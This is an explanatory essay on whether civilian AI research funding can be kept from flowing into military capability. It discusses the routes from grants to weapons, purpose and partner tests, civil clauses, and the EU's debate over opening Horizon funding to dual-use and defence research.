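# Whether Civilian AI Research Funding Can Be Kept from Flowing into Military Capability

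## What would have to be separated, and how research reaches armed forces

Civilian research funding is public research money from a body whose declared purpose is not defence, such as a science ministry or a research council. Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) research it pays for is also useful to armed forces. Software that finds flooded houses in aerial photographs uses much the same methods as software that finds tanks. Some researchers, universities and legislators want to keep this research from reaching armed forces. Some governments want to speed up the transfer, and some want to stop it only when it would benefit a rival's army. Whether any of them can succeed depends on how research gets from a grant to a weapon and on what would count as stopping it.

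Government research budgets have shifted towards defence, which makes the question more pressing. Across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, these budgets fell by 4.1% after inflation in 2024, while the defence part rose by 1.2% (OECD, 2026). The defence part grew by 11.5% in the European Union and by 17.9% in Japan. A laboratory there that loses a civilian grant has more defence money to apply for than before.

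### What the words cover

"Civilian" in this definition describes who pays and why, not the knowledge itself. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), part of the manual government statisticians use to count research and development (R&D), similarly sorts spending by the funder's primary objective. The manual's example is a fuel cell for remote military posts, which counts as defence because a defence ministry pays for it for defence reasons, even though the engineering concerns energy. If an energy ministry had paid for the same fuel cell to light mountain villages, it would count as energy, but an army could still buy it.

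A technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military purposes. The European Commission lists AI as dual-use, along with satellites, advanced materials and drones. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that the term now also covers research that is "dual-use by design", meaning that both uses are planned from the outset. Such research has been far less common in Europe than in the United States. Most of the trouble over civilian grants concerns the older sense, in which research turns out to have a military use that nobody planned.

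AI is also a general-purpose technology. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) use three criteria from economists to define such technologies: they keep improving for a long time, have many different uses across many industries, and bring their full benefit only when the things around them change too. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they gave each machine its own motor. All general-purpose technologies are dual-use, but some dual-use technologies, such as the aircraft engines that both airlines and air forces need, have too narrow a range of uses to be general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces must draw on the civilian economy for the talent, firms and infrastructure behind a general-purpose technology, because most of its development happens there.

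Military capability is what armed forces can do. According to *Strategic Direction and Military Capability* (2023), the UK Ministry of Defence defined it in 2015 as a combination of equipment, trained personnel and support. Before a research paper can contribute to it, somebody has to turn the paper into equipment, gather data that resemble battlefield conditions, test the result, buy it in quantity and teach soldiers to use it. A country that has an idea early may not complete these steps. Ding and Dafoe write that the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for the military to take full advantage of them, and Britain was among the countries that led.

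### From a grant to a weapon

Suppose a research council gives a university group a three-year grant to find damaged buildings and stranded vehicles in drone photographs taken after floods, so that rescue crews know where to go first. Nobody in the group is interested in weapons. They label a large set of aerial images, train a model on them and write two papers.

Research reaches armed forces most directly through publication. The group posts its papers, code, labelled images and model weights, which are the numbers set by training that anyone can load to run the model. An engineer at a military laboratory in any country downloads them, continues the training on footage of armoured vehicles, shrinks the model to fit the chip inside a small drone, connects it to the camera and steering, and tests it in smoke and against camouflage. This work may well cost more than the original grant, but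 the laboratory has skipped the early stages, and neither the council nor the group hears about it.

Reuse of this kind does happen. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that many existing AI weapon systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge. The extent of this reuse is harder to establish. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022) mapped citations among European and German patents and found little diffusion of AI between the civilian and defence sectors. This is evidence against the idea that all civilian AI research reaches the military, but patent citations do not record when someone downloads a model or hires its author. A larger study of computer vision, the flood project's field, points the other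 way. Kalluri and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents and concluded that the field increasingly feeds surveillance technology, as Nature Asia (2025) reported. Surveillance includes policing and commercial uses, so the study does not give a military share.

Research also reaches armed forces through people. When the grant ends, the doctoral student who built the model takes a job with a defence contractor. Even without any files, the student brings tacit knowledge, the know-how that papers and code do not fully record, such as which labels were unreliable, which training runs failed, and why the model mistakes wet roofs for lorries.

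Meanwhile two other members of the group start a company to sell flood maps to insurers. The insurers hesitate but a defence ministry buys, and within a year most of the company's engineers are working on vehicle tracking. This is plausible. The European Commission's *White Paper On options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024) lists the lack of first customers, especially in the public sector, among the reasons European dual-use innovations fail to reach the market, and a defence ministry is such a customer. EU money increasingly helps companies sell to defence ministries, through a €100 million call for defence firms that want to grow (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026) and through AGILE, a defence innovation programme on which Parliament and Council reached a deal in July, according to the European Parliament's *EU defence innovation* (2026).

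Defence ministries can acquire a research group's work through procurement without any contact with the group. A ministry may order surveillance drones from a contractor whose software supplier long ago built the group's published method into a standard product. Ministries and their agencies also look for civilian research they can use. In the White Paper, the Commission says that its staff and the European Defence Agency scan the results of civil programmes for defence potential, and it describes its "spin-in" calls, which fund the adaptation of civilian results to military use, as highly successful. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) is about bringing commercial AI companies into US defence work by contract, and computer vision is one of its examples of research that advances both civilian and military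 uses.

A civilian team can also become a defence team without any staff, computers or images moving. If the flood team works in a national institute that the government pays for, the government can rewrite the institute's purpose and give the team a defence task in the next budget year.

The routes overlap in practice. The same start-up can use the published weights, hire the former student and sell to the ministry. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026), a study of research funding in Estonia that draws on earlier work, reports that civilian and defence AI research can mix through shared methods, personnel, infrastructures and evaluation practices. Evaluation is the least obvious of these. A military laboratory can choose a model using a public test that civilian researchers built to rank them.

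### The rules that try to block the way

Under a purpose test, a funder judges a project by the use its applicants intend. The best-known example governs Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Under the European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), applicants confirm that their work has an exclusively civil focus, scientific reviewers check the proposal, and officials can check again while the project runs. Work on dual-use technology and projects with military partners may qualify if the intended application is civil. The Commission gives the defence research agencies of Britain, Sweden and Norway as examples of past participants. The flood project passes this test because its applicants do intend a civil use. A civil clause, by which a university commits itself to research only for peaceful or civilian purposes, usually works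 on the same principle. The test is weak because the dual-use potential of research is difficult to predict, even when its purpose is purely civil, as the Commission concedes in the White Paper.

A partner test restricts research according to who takes part in a project or pays for it. It is the main tool of research security, the rules meant to stop foreign states from acquiring sensitive research through collaboration, recruitment or theft. Under such a test, the flood group may work with almost anyone except a laboratory controlled by a rival's army. Export controls include a version of this test, since authorities can require a permit because of the end user as well as because an item is on a list. EU law exempts basic scientific research from those controls, though SIPRI finds that the exemption is applied inconsistently.

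The purpose test and the partner test are easy to confuse, but a project can pass one and fail the other. If a navy joins the flood project to help with search and rescue, the project keeps its civil purpose, but a strict partner test would exclude the navy. Two friendly universities designing a guided missile would pass the partner test and fail the purpose test.

A use restriction is a condition, usually in a licence or contract, on what people may do with a result once it exists. The group could release its weights under a licence that forbids use in weapons. Such a condition can still apply after the result leaves the group, but it works only if somebody notices a breach inside a military laboratory and can take it to court.

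| Route | Purpose test | Partner test | Use restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Screens out projects with a military aim; leaves the results of all others open | Leaves it open: a reader needs no partnership | Covers code, data and weights; leaves the ideas in the papers open |
| People changing jobs | Leaves it open | Reaches foreign recruitment and joint posts, rarely a job with a domestic contractor | Covers files, not know-how |
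| Start-ups | Covers the grant; the company can sell to a ministry afterwards | Can block foreign investors and buyers, rarely the home ministry | Binds the company if the university licensed its code or patents on that condition |
| Procurement | Leaves it open: the grant is long over | Can hinder foreign buyers through export controls | Binds a supplier whose product contains the licensed material |
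| Redirected institute | Holds until the government rewrites the institute's purpose | Leaves it open: the payer has not changed | Leaves it open where the institute owns its results |

Nothing in the table closes the publication route. A funder could close it only by forbidding the group to publish, which would also keep the method from other countries' rescue services.

### What "kept from" can mean

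People who disagree about whether civilian research can be kept from military use often use the same words for different aims. The aim can be *no deliberate contribution*, where nobody on the civilian side sets out to do military work. It can be *no benefit*, where no armed force anywhere gains from the research. Or it can be *delay or added cost* for one particular armed force, which gets the result later or pays more for it, while other armed forces are unaffected.

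The flood project shows how much these aims differ. When the group publishes, it has not deliberately contributed to any army. The no-benefit aim fails as soon as one military engineer makes good use of the download, and the group could prevent that only by keeping the work secret or giving up the project. Delay for a particular army is a matter of degree. If the council had refused a joint project with that army's laboratory, the laboratory would have had to work without the group's help, which might have set it back a few months or not at all.

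Much of the dispute comes from mixing these meanings. Critics who find a civilian model inside a drone can fairly call civil-only funding a failure if the aim was to benefit no army, but the finding is irrelevant if the aim was to keep universities from building drones. Defenders make the reverse mistake when they cite a record of purely civil projects as evidence that armies gained nothing. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) argues that civilian products are not optimised for military tasks. This concerns how much armies benefit, and even if it is right, it doesn't settle whether a physicist ought to accept a defence contract.

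Clearing up the vocabulary does not settle everything, because people also disagree about how much armed forces gain, what the barriers cost, and who should bear that cost. The main positions are these:

- Separation cannot work, because armed forces draw on the same general-purpose technology as everyone else and the label on a grant does not change what its results can do.
- Civilian-only funding is workable and worth having, which is the view of FONAS, a German association of scientists who work on disarmament, when it calls for a stronger separation of civilian and military research.
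- Barriers should target particular armed forces and leave most open research, and one's own military, alone.
- Control belongs at the point of use, where Simmons-Edler and colleagues would base oversight on how an AI weapon system behaves, partly because they fear that governments will otherwise restrict the research itself.

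## The case that separation cannot work

The view that separation cannot work now has official backing in Europe. In July 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, called the division between civil and defence applications "very often artificial" while explaining why the Commission wanted to open the next Horizon programme to dual use by default, according to Science Business. By June 2026 the EU was extending its research funding to defence, EUbusiness reported.

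The Heitor report urged the EU to accept that dual use "occurs naturally given the ubiquitous nature of modern technology". Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness called for defence considerations to be built into EU work on critical technologies such as AI. Richardson, Renda and colleagues (2025), an expert group that advises the Commission, review both reports in *Making the most of EU Research and Innovation Investments*. They go further, calling for EU research programmes to plan for both civilian and military uses from the start.

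Calling the division between civilian and military AI research "artificial" can mean several things. It can mean that AI methods are neither civil nor military, that nobody can stop an army from reading a paper, that civilian money frees up military money, or that the division's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. These claims rest on different premises, some much better than others.

### The same method sorts parcels and finds targets

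A parcel company and an artillery unit both want software that finds a particular kind of object in a picture. Researchers who improve object detection for one usually improve it for the other, because most of the improvement lies in how a network learns from labelled images, whatever the images show. To get from there to the conclusion that separation is hopeless, the argument needs two more premises:

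- When a funder decides on a grant, it cannot tell which use will follow.
- Armed forces can take the shared part and finish the job themselves.

History gives this argument considerable support. Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis is that armed forces depend on civilian industry, which should favour countries where that industry is strong. Their test case is electricity up to the end of the First World War. Armies and navies used it for searchlights, telegraphs, radio and firing guns, and hardly anyone foresaw which of these would matter. Many commentators expected electric death rays, but the largest gains came from communications. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who helped lead the electrification of the US military, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Grant reviewers are unlikely to predict the military uses of AI research any better.

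Russia before the First World War is an example of an army without a strong civilian electrical industry behind it. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had no leading electrical firms and depended on foreign suppliers for parts such as high-voltage transformers. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had twenty-five telephones. The Germans had access to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia stayed far closer to Britain in submarines, a much narrower technology, so general backwardness does not fully explain its weakness in electrical technology. On this evidence, a government that wanted to keep its civilian research from helping its own army would have to give up much of the industry that grows around that research.

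In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe study the difficulty of telling military from civilian uses of technology in the context of arms-control treaties between states. They rate 24 weapon technologies on two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell whether a state's activity is civilian or military. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both versions go through the same development, how each version is deployed, and how fast one could be converted into the other. *Integration* is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high on integration.

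When a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, a treaty needs close inspection to catch cheating. But if the technology is also widespread, close inspection is dangerous because inspectors learn much else about the state they are inspecting. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", in which states reject almost every form of agreement.

| | Few, specialised uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and economy |
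|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on each side's own intelligence or on limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: almost no agreements |

The civilian and military uses of a technology can become easier or harder to separate over time. An attempt to freeze ballistic missiles in 1964 failed largely because the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Civilian and military drones were easy to separate until cheap commercial models spread.

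Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the 24 technologies they tested. They left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, partly because including them would have tilted the test in favour of their theory. But they forecast that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, so that telling them apart will require access to the inner workings. States will refuse that access, they expect, because the same AI will be inside so many other systems. They suggest that governments manage what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

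The forecast is plausible for treaties, but only half of it carries over to research grants. Unlike a rival superpower, a research council can read the proposal, ask for progress reports, visit the laboratory and withhold the last payment, and the laboratory reveals no state secrets by letting it in. Integration, the variable that makes inspection dangerous, is therefore hardly a problem for a funder.

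How hard it is to tell civilian from military uses depends on the stage of the work. Richardson and colleagues describe research in its early phases as typically not specific to civil or military use. In the intermediate phases, knowledge of what users need shapes the work, and sometimes users join the project. A project on learning from very few labelled images could have civilian or military uses, but if a project trains a detector on footage of armoured vehicles for a drone that an army supplies, a reviewer can see from the list of data that its use is military.

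The premise about foresight therefore holds for methods and mostly fails for adaptation. The general-purpose argument is strong against anyone who wants no army to benefit from civilian research, but it gives little reason to reject a rule that universities should not sign contracts to adapt results for weapons. The argument may get stronger with time. Richardson and colleagues note that for some technologies the phases now lie very close together, and large general models are probably among them. If an engineer can describe the target in a sentence instead of labelling thousands of images, a university has less adaptation work to refuse.

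### Anyone can read a paper

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and excluding people is impractical. Published research comes close on both counts. If a research council pays for a paper and requires open access, a hospital and a missile laboratory can both read it as soon as it appears.

Richardson and colleagues accept that researchers often have no direct influence over how their work is used once they share it. They also describe a "strong dual-use thesis", which holds that all research is dual-use because discovery is unpredictable, scientists cannot control what others do with their findings, and many civilian breakthroughs later found military uses. Their examples include computing, antibiotics and GPS, although the US military built GPS for its own use. The rival "weak" thesis holds that only some research is dual-use.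 The strong thesis seems about right for AI methods.

The conclusion that civilian research money might as well be military also assumes that the funded group will publish, that anyone can read what it publishes, and that reading it gives an army most of what it needs.

Publishing is usually a choice. Richardson and colleagues themselves suggest delaying publication or sharing data selectively where the security risk is serious, though a delay would affect every reader. Publishing a paper makes its ideas available to every reader, but a group can still hold back the data and model weights or release them on conditions.

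The weakest assumption is that armed forces can use a technology once they can read about it, and political scientists disagree about it. In 2018, Michael Horowitz described a scenario in which military algorithms closely resemble civilian ones, so that advances spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gap between the United States and the rest. Ding and Dafoe think this confuses access to a technology with the ability to use it. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and engineers in every country could read about them. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900. The US Navy could have adopted radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The Russian army still had hardly any working signals in 1914. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow the same pattern, and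 think a wide base of ordinary AI engineers will matter more to armed forces than star researchers.

By analogy with electricity, the 2021 paper "Engines of Power" suggested that AI's main military effects could take until around the 2050s, though it allowed that adoption might be speeding up in general. That timetable deserves limited trust. Armed forces already field weapons that rely on civilian models, so any long delay would apply only to the reorganisation of whole armies. Studies of patents and papers also disagree about how much passes from civilian AI research into other uses.

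The best evidence that papers do not convey everything civilian researchers know comes from people who want more dual-use research. Richardson and colleagues write that the dual-use potential of research increases only if civilian and military researchers exchange tacit knowledge as well as what they can write down. If military researchers merely gain access to civilian programmes and knowledge flows stay the same, the result is "a re-labelling only of the research". This seems right, and it counts against the claim that separation cannot work. If armed forces gain most from working alongside civilian researchers, a university that refuses to work with them denies them a real benefit.

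### Money and staff that move

Money is fungible, meaning that any euro can replace any other. Suppose a science ministry buys computers for a university's AI department. The university no longer has to buy them and can spend the savings on a defence project. On this view, a civilian-only condition changes which euro pays for which item but not the amount of military research.

For this to happen, the grant has to replace money that somebody would have spent anyway, and the money released has to go to defence. If G is the grant, d the share of it that replaces other spending, and s the share of the released money that goes to defence, then

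defence gain = G × d × s.

If 30% of a €10 million civilian grant replaces money the university would have spent anyway, and the university puts 10% of what it saves into defence work, that work gains €300,000, or 3% of the grant. If the shares are 90% and 50%, it gains €4.5 million. These percentages are invented. The argument that civilian grants free up money for defence holds only if both shares are high, and the fact that money is interchangeable doesn't show how large either one is.

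Fungibility helps defence most clearly when a civilian research grant comes from outside the national budget. For example, EU money can let a member state cut its own contribution to a laboratory and spend the difference on its army. When one treasury funds both the research council and the defence ministry, a grant to the council initially leaves less for the ministry.

Most of the available evidence on budgets concerns the opposite effect, in which defence spending draws money away from civilian research. Richardson and colleagues call it naive to expect the coming surge in defence spending to leave civilian research funds untouched, and they propose dual-use funding partly so that civilian research gets some benefit from it. The OECD figures for 2024 fit this worry, since defence research budgets rose while the total fell, but one year of totals cannot show whether defence research replaced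 civilian research. A proper test of the effect of civilian grants would compare laboratories that narrowly won them with laboratories that narrowly lost, and check whether the winners' defence work grew afterwards. Until someone does this for AI, the claim that civilian grants indirectly fund defence is a guess.

Engineers have moved in both directions between military and civilian work. Fiske complained in 1896 that most of the sailors and officers who became proficient in electricity left for colleges and companies, and that "so far as helping the Navy goes, their services are lost". Two years later, in the war with Spain, a vice-president of General Electric raised a volunteer corps of a thousand engineers and mechanics, which became the foundation for the work of American military engineers in the First World War. A civilian AI programme may well have both effects, competing with defence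 laboratories for engineers now and training people whom the armed forces can call on in an emergency. No grant condition could prevent the second effect, short of training fewer people.

### What separation costs

The remaining argument, that separation wastes money, weakens defence and drives companies abroad, is hard to reconcile with the others. If armies already get all they need from published research, keeping them out of civilian programmes cannot weaken defence very much. Someone who says both that separation is impossible and that it leaves Europe exposed must think it keeps something from armies, presumably joint projects and know-how.

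Part of the appeal of linking civilian and defence research is financial. The European Defence Fund has €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, while the Commission has proposed €175 billion for the next seven-year Horizon programme. Sauli Niinistö, the former Finnish president, argued in a 2024 report for the EU that closer links between defence and civil security would make better use of scarce resources. Richardson and colleagues expect sharing research and infrastructure costs to cut duplication and speed up development.

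Some of that saving is surely available, since a civilian group and an army laboratory that both need a computing cluster could share one. But Richardson and colleagues add that defence requirements are much more specific and more costly than civilian ones, and that sharing brings confidentiality rules and security clearances. An army that wants to find vehicles under camouflage will need its own images, whoever paid for the original method. It will also keep many of its results secret, so civilian groups would still repeat some of its work even if every civilian-only rule disappeared.

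Newer evidence supports the claim about companies. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) reports on a study for STOA, the European Parliament's panel for technology assessment, due for presentation on 26 November 2026. Researchers from the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services assessed the civilian and military potential of seven groups of emerging technologies, including AI, over the next ten to fifteen years. They recommend that the EU give priority to dual-use technologies and their commercialisation in its 2028–2034 budget. Across all seven groups, they found that discoveries made in Europe tend to become products elsewhere. In quantum technology, few regions can match Europe's density of researchers and papers, yet it holds only about a tenth of the patents, while the United States holds nearly half. European biotech companies often move to the United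 States or China to grow.

This is a real problem, but it is doubtful that civilian-only research rules cause much of it. Nadine Whelpton, who co-wrote the study, said that if she had to name a single barrier, it would be risk capital when a company scales up. Rules about research grants apply years earlier. A biotech company that leaves to find investors for a new drug was also probably never going to sell to an army. The rules could have done more harm where public money buys shares in young companies, but the Commission has since cleared the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, to invest in dual-use technologies.

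Opening civilian programmes has drawbacks too. Richardson and colleagues warn that defence scrutiny and national preferences would make it difficult to involve foreign researchers, including doctoral students. Switzerland, an associated country in EU research, has demanded that the next programme stay purely civilian, partly because it fears being excluded from some projects. Opening the programmes could also complicate the prospective association of Canada, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. Countries would have to weigh security against cooperation even in research on global challenges, where they now have little reason to hold back. Richardson and colleagues still expect dual-use research to raise the EU's GDP and productivity, but they do not quantify the gains or the possible loss of partners.

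## The case for civilian-only funding

Most defenders of civilian-only funding accept that armies read published papers. Jürgen Scheffran of Hamburg University concedes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* that civil clauses cannot remove the military relevance of civilian research. *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence research and innovation* (2026), from CESAER, an association of European universities of science and technology, treats virtually all frontier science in strategic fields as potentially useful for both civilian and military purposes. Defenders argue that it still matters who pays, what researchers agree to do, and who may take part.

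The Science4Peace Forum, which includes many physicists, and FONAS want public universities to do no military research. The European university associations want less. They would keep the Horizon programme civilian and let other funds pay for defence research. Both the scientists and the associations worry about trust and money, but only the scientists rely much on a moral argument.

### Responsibility

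The Forum bases its moral argument on the example of nuclear weapons. Governments decided to build them, but scientists made the weapons possible, so in the Forum's view scientists share responsibility for any military project they take part in, directly or indirectly. In 1957 eighteen West German scientists, including Otto Hahn and Max Born, declared that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons.

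Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Anyone who knowingly helps with a wrong shares responsibility for it.
- A researcher who signs a contract to adapt a detector for an attack drone knowingly helps with what the army does with that drone.
- If the researcher has good reason to expect the army to do wrong with it, the researcher should refuse.

This argument is about complicity, and it applies much better to contracts than to papers. Researchers who only publish do not set out to help any army, and the Forum asks less of them. It wants them to assess the risk of harmful uses when they apply for a grant, still publish openly, and speak out if anyone uses their results for war.

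People who accept the first two steps can still disagree about the third. A researcher who thinks Ukraine is right to shoot down Russian missiles doesn't believe that helping would make them complicit in a wrong, and may think it wrong to refuse. The Forum does rank help with arms control and disarmament differently from help with weapons. But complicity alone cannot justify a rule for a whole university whose members disagree about which wars are just.

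A better argument for such a rule is that it protects individual choice. FONAS argues that without civil clauses the ethical decision falls on each scientist alone, while outside funding and career incentives pull towards military work. A doctoral student whose supervisor has just won a drone contract would find it hard to object. Alexander Glazov, who works at the DESY accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, makes a similar point about colleagues who chose fundamental physics because it was not military. If DESY changed course, they would have to work against their convictions or leave a laboratory where they have spent much of their careers. Glazov does not ask for an end to military research but, if it must grow, would put it in dedicated facilities for people who want to do it.

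Some researchers object to military funding itself. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of the Pentagon's calls for research proposals, concludes that the label "basic research" shelters researchers from the moral questions that military uses raise. *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) urges people who build AI for games to help one another give up defence funding, including "non-military" grants from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One of its reasons is that a military presence at games conferences makes the military seem normal and helps it recruit. This claim about respectability is much harder to assess than the claim about the drone contract, because nobody can link a talk on game-playing to a particular attack.

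Few machine-learning researchers seem to have gone that far. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed them and found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Opposition was strongest for the work closest to killing, which fits the complicity argument. The survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the percentages may have changed.

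### "Someone else will do it"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably do the research faster. If only the results matter, George should take the job.

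The hardest objection to civil clauses is that refusing a contract changes only who does the work. If one university refuses, another accepts, and the army still gets its drone. The refusal may even make things worse, if the group that refused would have insisted on better safeguards. *Science for Peace* does not answer this objection.

Williams himself replied that people are responsible for what they do in a way that they are not responsible for what others do. A pharmacist who sells poison to a customer planning a murder is not excused by the fact that the shop across the road would have sold it too. This seems right about blame, but it does little to help a research minister, who has to ask whether a rule changes anything.

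Refusing military work can change outcomes if research groups refuse together. Suppose ten groups could do the work, and each accepts because it believes the other nine would. The army can then choose among ten groups, and refusing alone is pointless only because the others share that belief. If all ten had refused, the army would have had to manage without them. Civil clauses are a way of refusing together, and *Science for Peace* counts more than 70 German universities and research institutions that have one. These clauses do not bind defence contractors or universities abroad, so they affect outcomes only to the extent that the army has trouble finding equally good help there.

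### How much delay refusal buys

Scheffran writes that civil clauses can raise the barriers to military research, but does not say by how much. The size of the barrier depends on how much longer the work takes without the people who refuse to do it.

Suppose a defence team wants to turn the flood group's published model into a vehicle detector. Using invented numbers, say the team needs 12 months working alone, because it has to collect its own images and rediscover what the group learned by trial and error. With the group's time, data and help in adapting the model, it needs 4 months, so the group's refusal to help would delay the detector by 8 months.

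The team will look for other help, however, so the real delay is

delay = time with the best help still available − time with the authors.

- If a competing group knows the field almost as well and can finish in 5 months, refusal buys 1 month.
- If the defence team first spends 2 months finding that group, refusal buys 3.
- If a contractor hires the student who trained the model, refusal may buy almost nothing.
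- If better AI tools let the team finish alone in 6 months, refusal buys 2 at most.

The delay also depends on how many other groups could help. Say nine other groups are as good as the authors, and each would independently agree with a probability of 20%. The chance that all nine refuse is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so if a refusal by every group would cause an eight-month delay, the authors' refusal causes an average delay of 8 × 0.13, or roughly one month. If civil clauses became common enough to cut each group's probability to 5%, that chance would rise to 63%, and the average delay to five months. One group's refusal therefore causes little delay in a crowded field like computer vision, but a widely shared norm could cause a substantial one. Even the five-month estimate is too high, because a defence ministry can raise its offer until somebody accepts.

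A German university that refuses defence contracts mostly delays the German army and its allies, since it would seldom have helped a hostile state's laboratory anyway. People who reject all preparation for war can accept that, but a rearming government will see it as the policy's main drawback. The university associations, which do not oppose defence research, do not use the delay argument.

### Partners, students and data

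Laboratories that depend on foreign partners have a more practical reason to stay civilian. John Ellis of King's College London writes in *Science for Peace* that avoiding any military association played a key role in making CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, a global centre. Teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States, have worked there. Glazov notes that Russia paid about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, a giant X-ray laser that DESY operates, and thinks partners would be very unlikely to invest like this if DESY took up military research. Glazov also warns that military research would make DESY a target for cyberattacks and, in a war, possibly a legitimate military target in the middle of Hamburg.

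The Russian example also shows the limits of this argument. DESY was a purely civilian laboratory when it banned joint publications with sanctioned Russian and Belarusian institutions after the 2022 invasion, and CERN let its agreements with institutes in both countries lapse in 2024. Civilian status probably helped attract these partners, but it did not preserve the partnerships once governments and laboratories decided to cut ties. The Forum objects to those sanctions as well.

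AI groups need data and students, though they rarely need a foreign state to help pay for a particle accelerator. An aid agency that has to look neutral in a civil war can share its drone footage more easily with a flood group that no army funds. A student whose home country fears that army may also prefer such a group. These effects are plausible, but defenders of civilian-only funding give no count of the data sets or students that any AI group has lost by taking defence money. Leading American universities have taken Pentagon money for decades and still attract students from all over the world.

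The argument is stronger when it rests on the rules that come with military work rather than on how partners feel. In Science Business's *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*, René Repasi, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, expects secrecy and limits on foreign researchers, as Richardson and colleagues do, along with legal clauses and extensive paperwork. Seven university associations raise a further problem, for researchers' careers, in CESAER's *Proposed joint amendments to the FP10 legal texts* (2025) (FP10 is the next Horizon programme). Universities judge researchers largely by what they publish, so someone who spends three years on results that have to stay secret may have little to show a hiring committee. The damage depends on how many projects the rules cover. If they applied only to a few separate calls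 for proposals, they would hardly affect a group working on floods.

### Competing for the same money

Once defence projects can apply to a civilian programme, they compete with its other projects for funding. Repasi believes the Commission is trying to get as much defence funding as possible out of the EU budget, and that dual use is a way round the EU treaties, which bar that budget from directly funding member states' defence spending. The Commission has also proposed nearly doubling the programme's budget, but Repasi doubts that this is "such a great gift" if it comes with limits on how people do research.

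Whether civilian research gains or loses depends on two budgets. Let B be the budget a civilian-only programme would get, B′ the budget of the opened programme, and d the share of B′ that goes to defence. Civilian research comes out ahead if

B′ × (1 − d) > B.

Allowing defence projects into the EU's Horizon programme would harm civilian research if it received less than it would have under a civilian-only successor. Nobody knows how much that would have been, but if governments would have agreed to €165 billion, giving defence 6% of the proposed €175 billion would leave civilian research worse off. By comparison, defence would have to take more than 45%, ignoring inflation, for civilian research to receive less than the €95.5 billion that Times Higher Education's *Alarm over EU plan to use Horizon funding for defence* gives for the current, civilian-only programme.

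Defenders of civilian-only funding can also argue that defence does not need the Horizon money. According to Science Business, the Commission's budget proposal sets aside €131 billion for defence, security and space in a separate European Competitiveness Fund.

ALLEA, the federation of European academies of sciences and humanities, asked the Commission in 2024 to guarantee that money meant for civil research would not go to defence or security projects. But it opposed a separate fund for dual-use research, arguing that officials would have to set the fund's size before they knew how good the applications were, and that applicants would be tempted to exaggerate or invent military uses. ALLEA preferred to support dual-use projects within existing programmes. LERU, the League of European Research Universities, similarly does not want researchers to feel pressure to stress military applications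 to stay competitive, according to ERA Portal Austria's *LERU requests safeguards for dual-use research in FP10* (2026).

ALLEA's objection to the separate fund is good, but a shared programme protects civilian research only if somebody caps the defence share. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) reports that the EU's member governments have accepted a cap for one part of the programme. Their joint position of June 2026 limits the budget for defence-only calls in the European Innovation Council. In EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026), the seven associations also call for a bigger programme, with at least €200 billion and a protected budget.

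### How much separation the defenders want

The defenders' demands range from a complete break with the military to little more than a protected budget.

| Who | What they would accept | What "kept from" means for them |
|---|---|---|
| *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* | No defence money, even for non-military work | No deliberate contribution, in a very broad sense |
| Science4Peace Forum and FONAS | Military research in separate institutions | No deliberate contribution by universities; Scheffran's "barriers" add some delay |
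| The Guild, LERU and EUA | Dual-use calls with safeguards; defence research mostly or wholly from other funds | No deliberate contribution from Horizon money outside those calls |
| CESAER | Defence research by universities, from a separate fund | No deliberate contribution from the civil programme; armies are welcome to benefit |
| ALLEA | Dual-use projects in existing programmes | None of the three meanings; it protects the budget |

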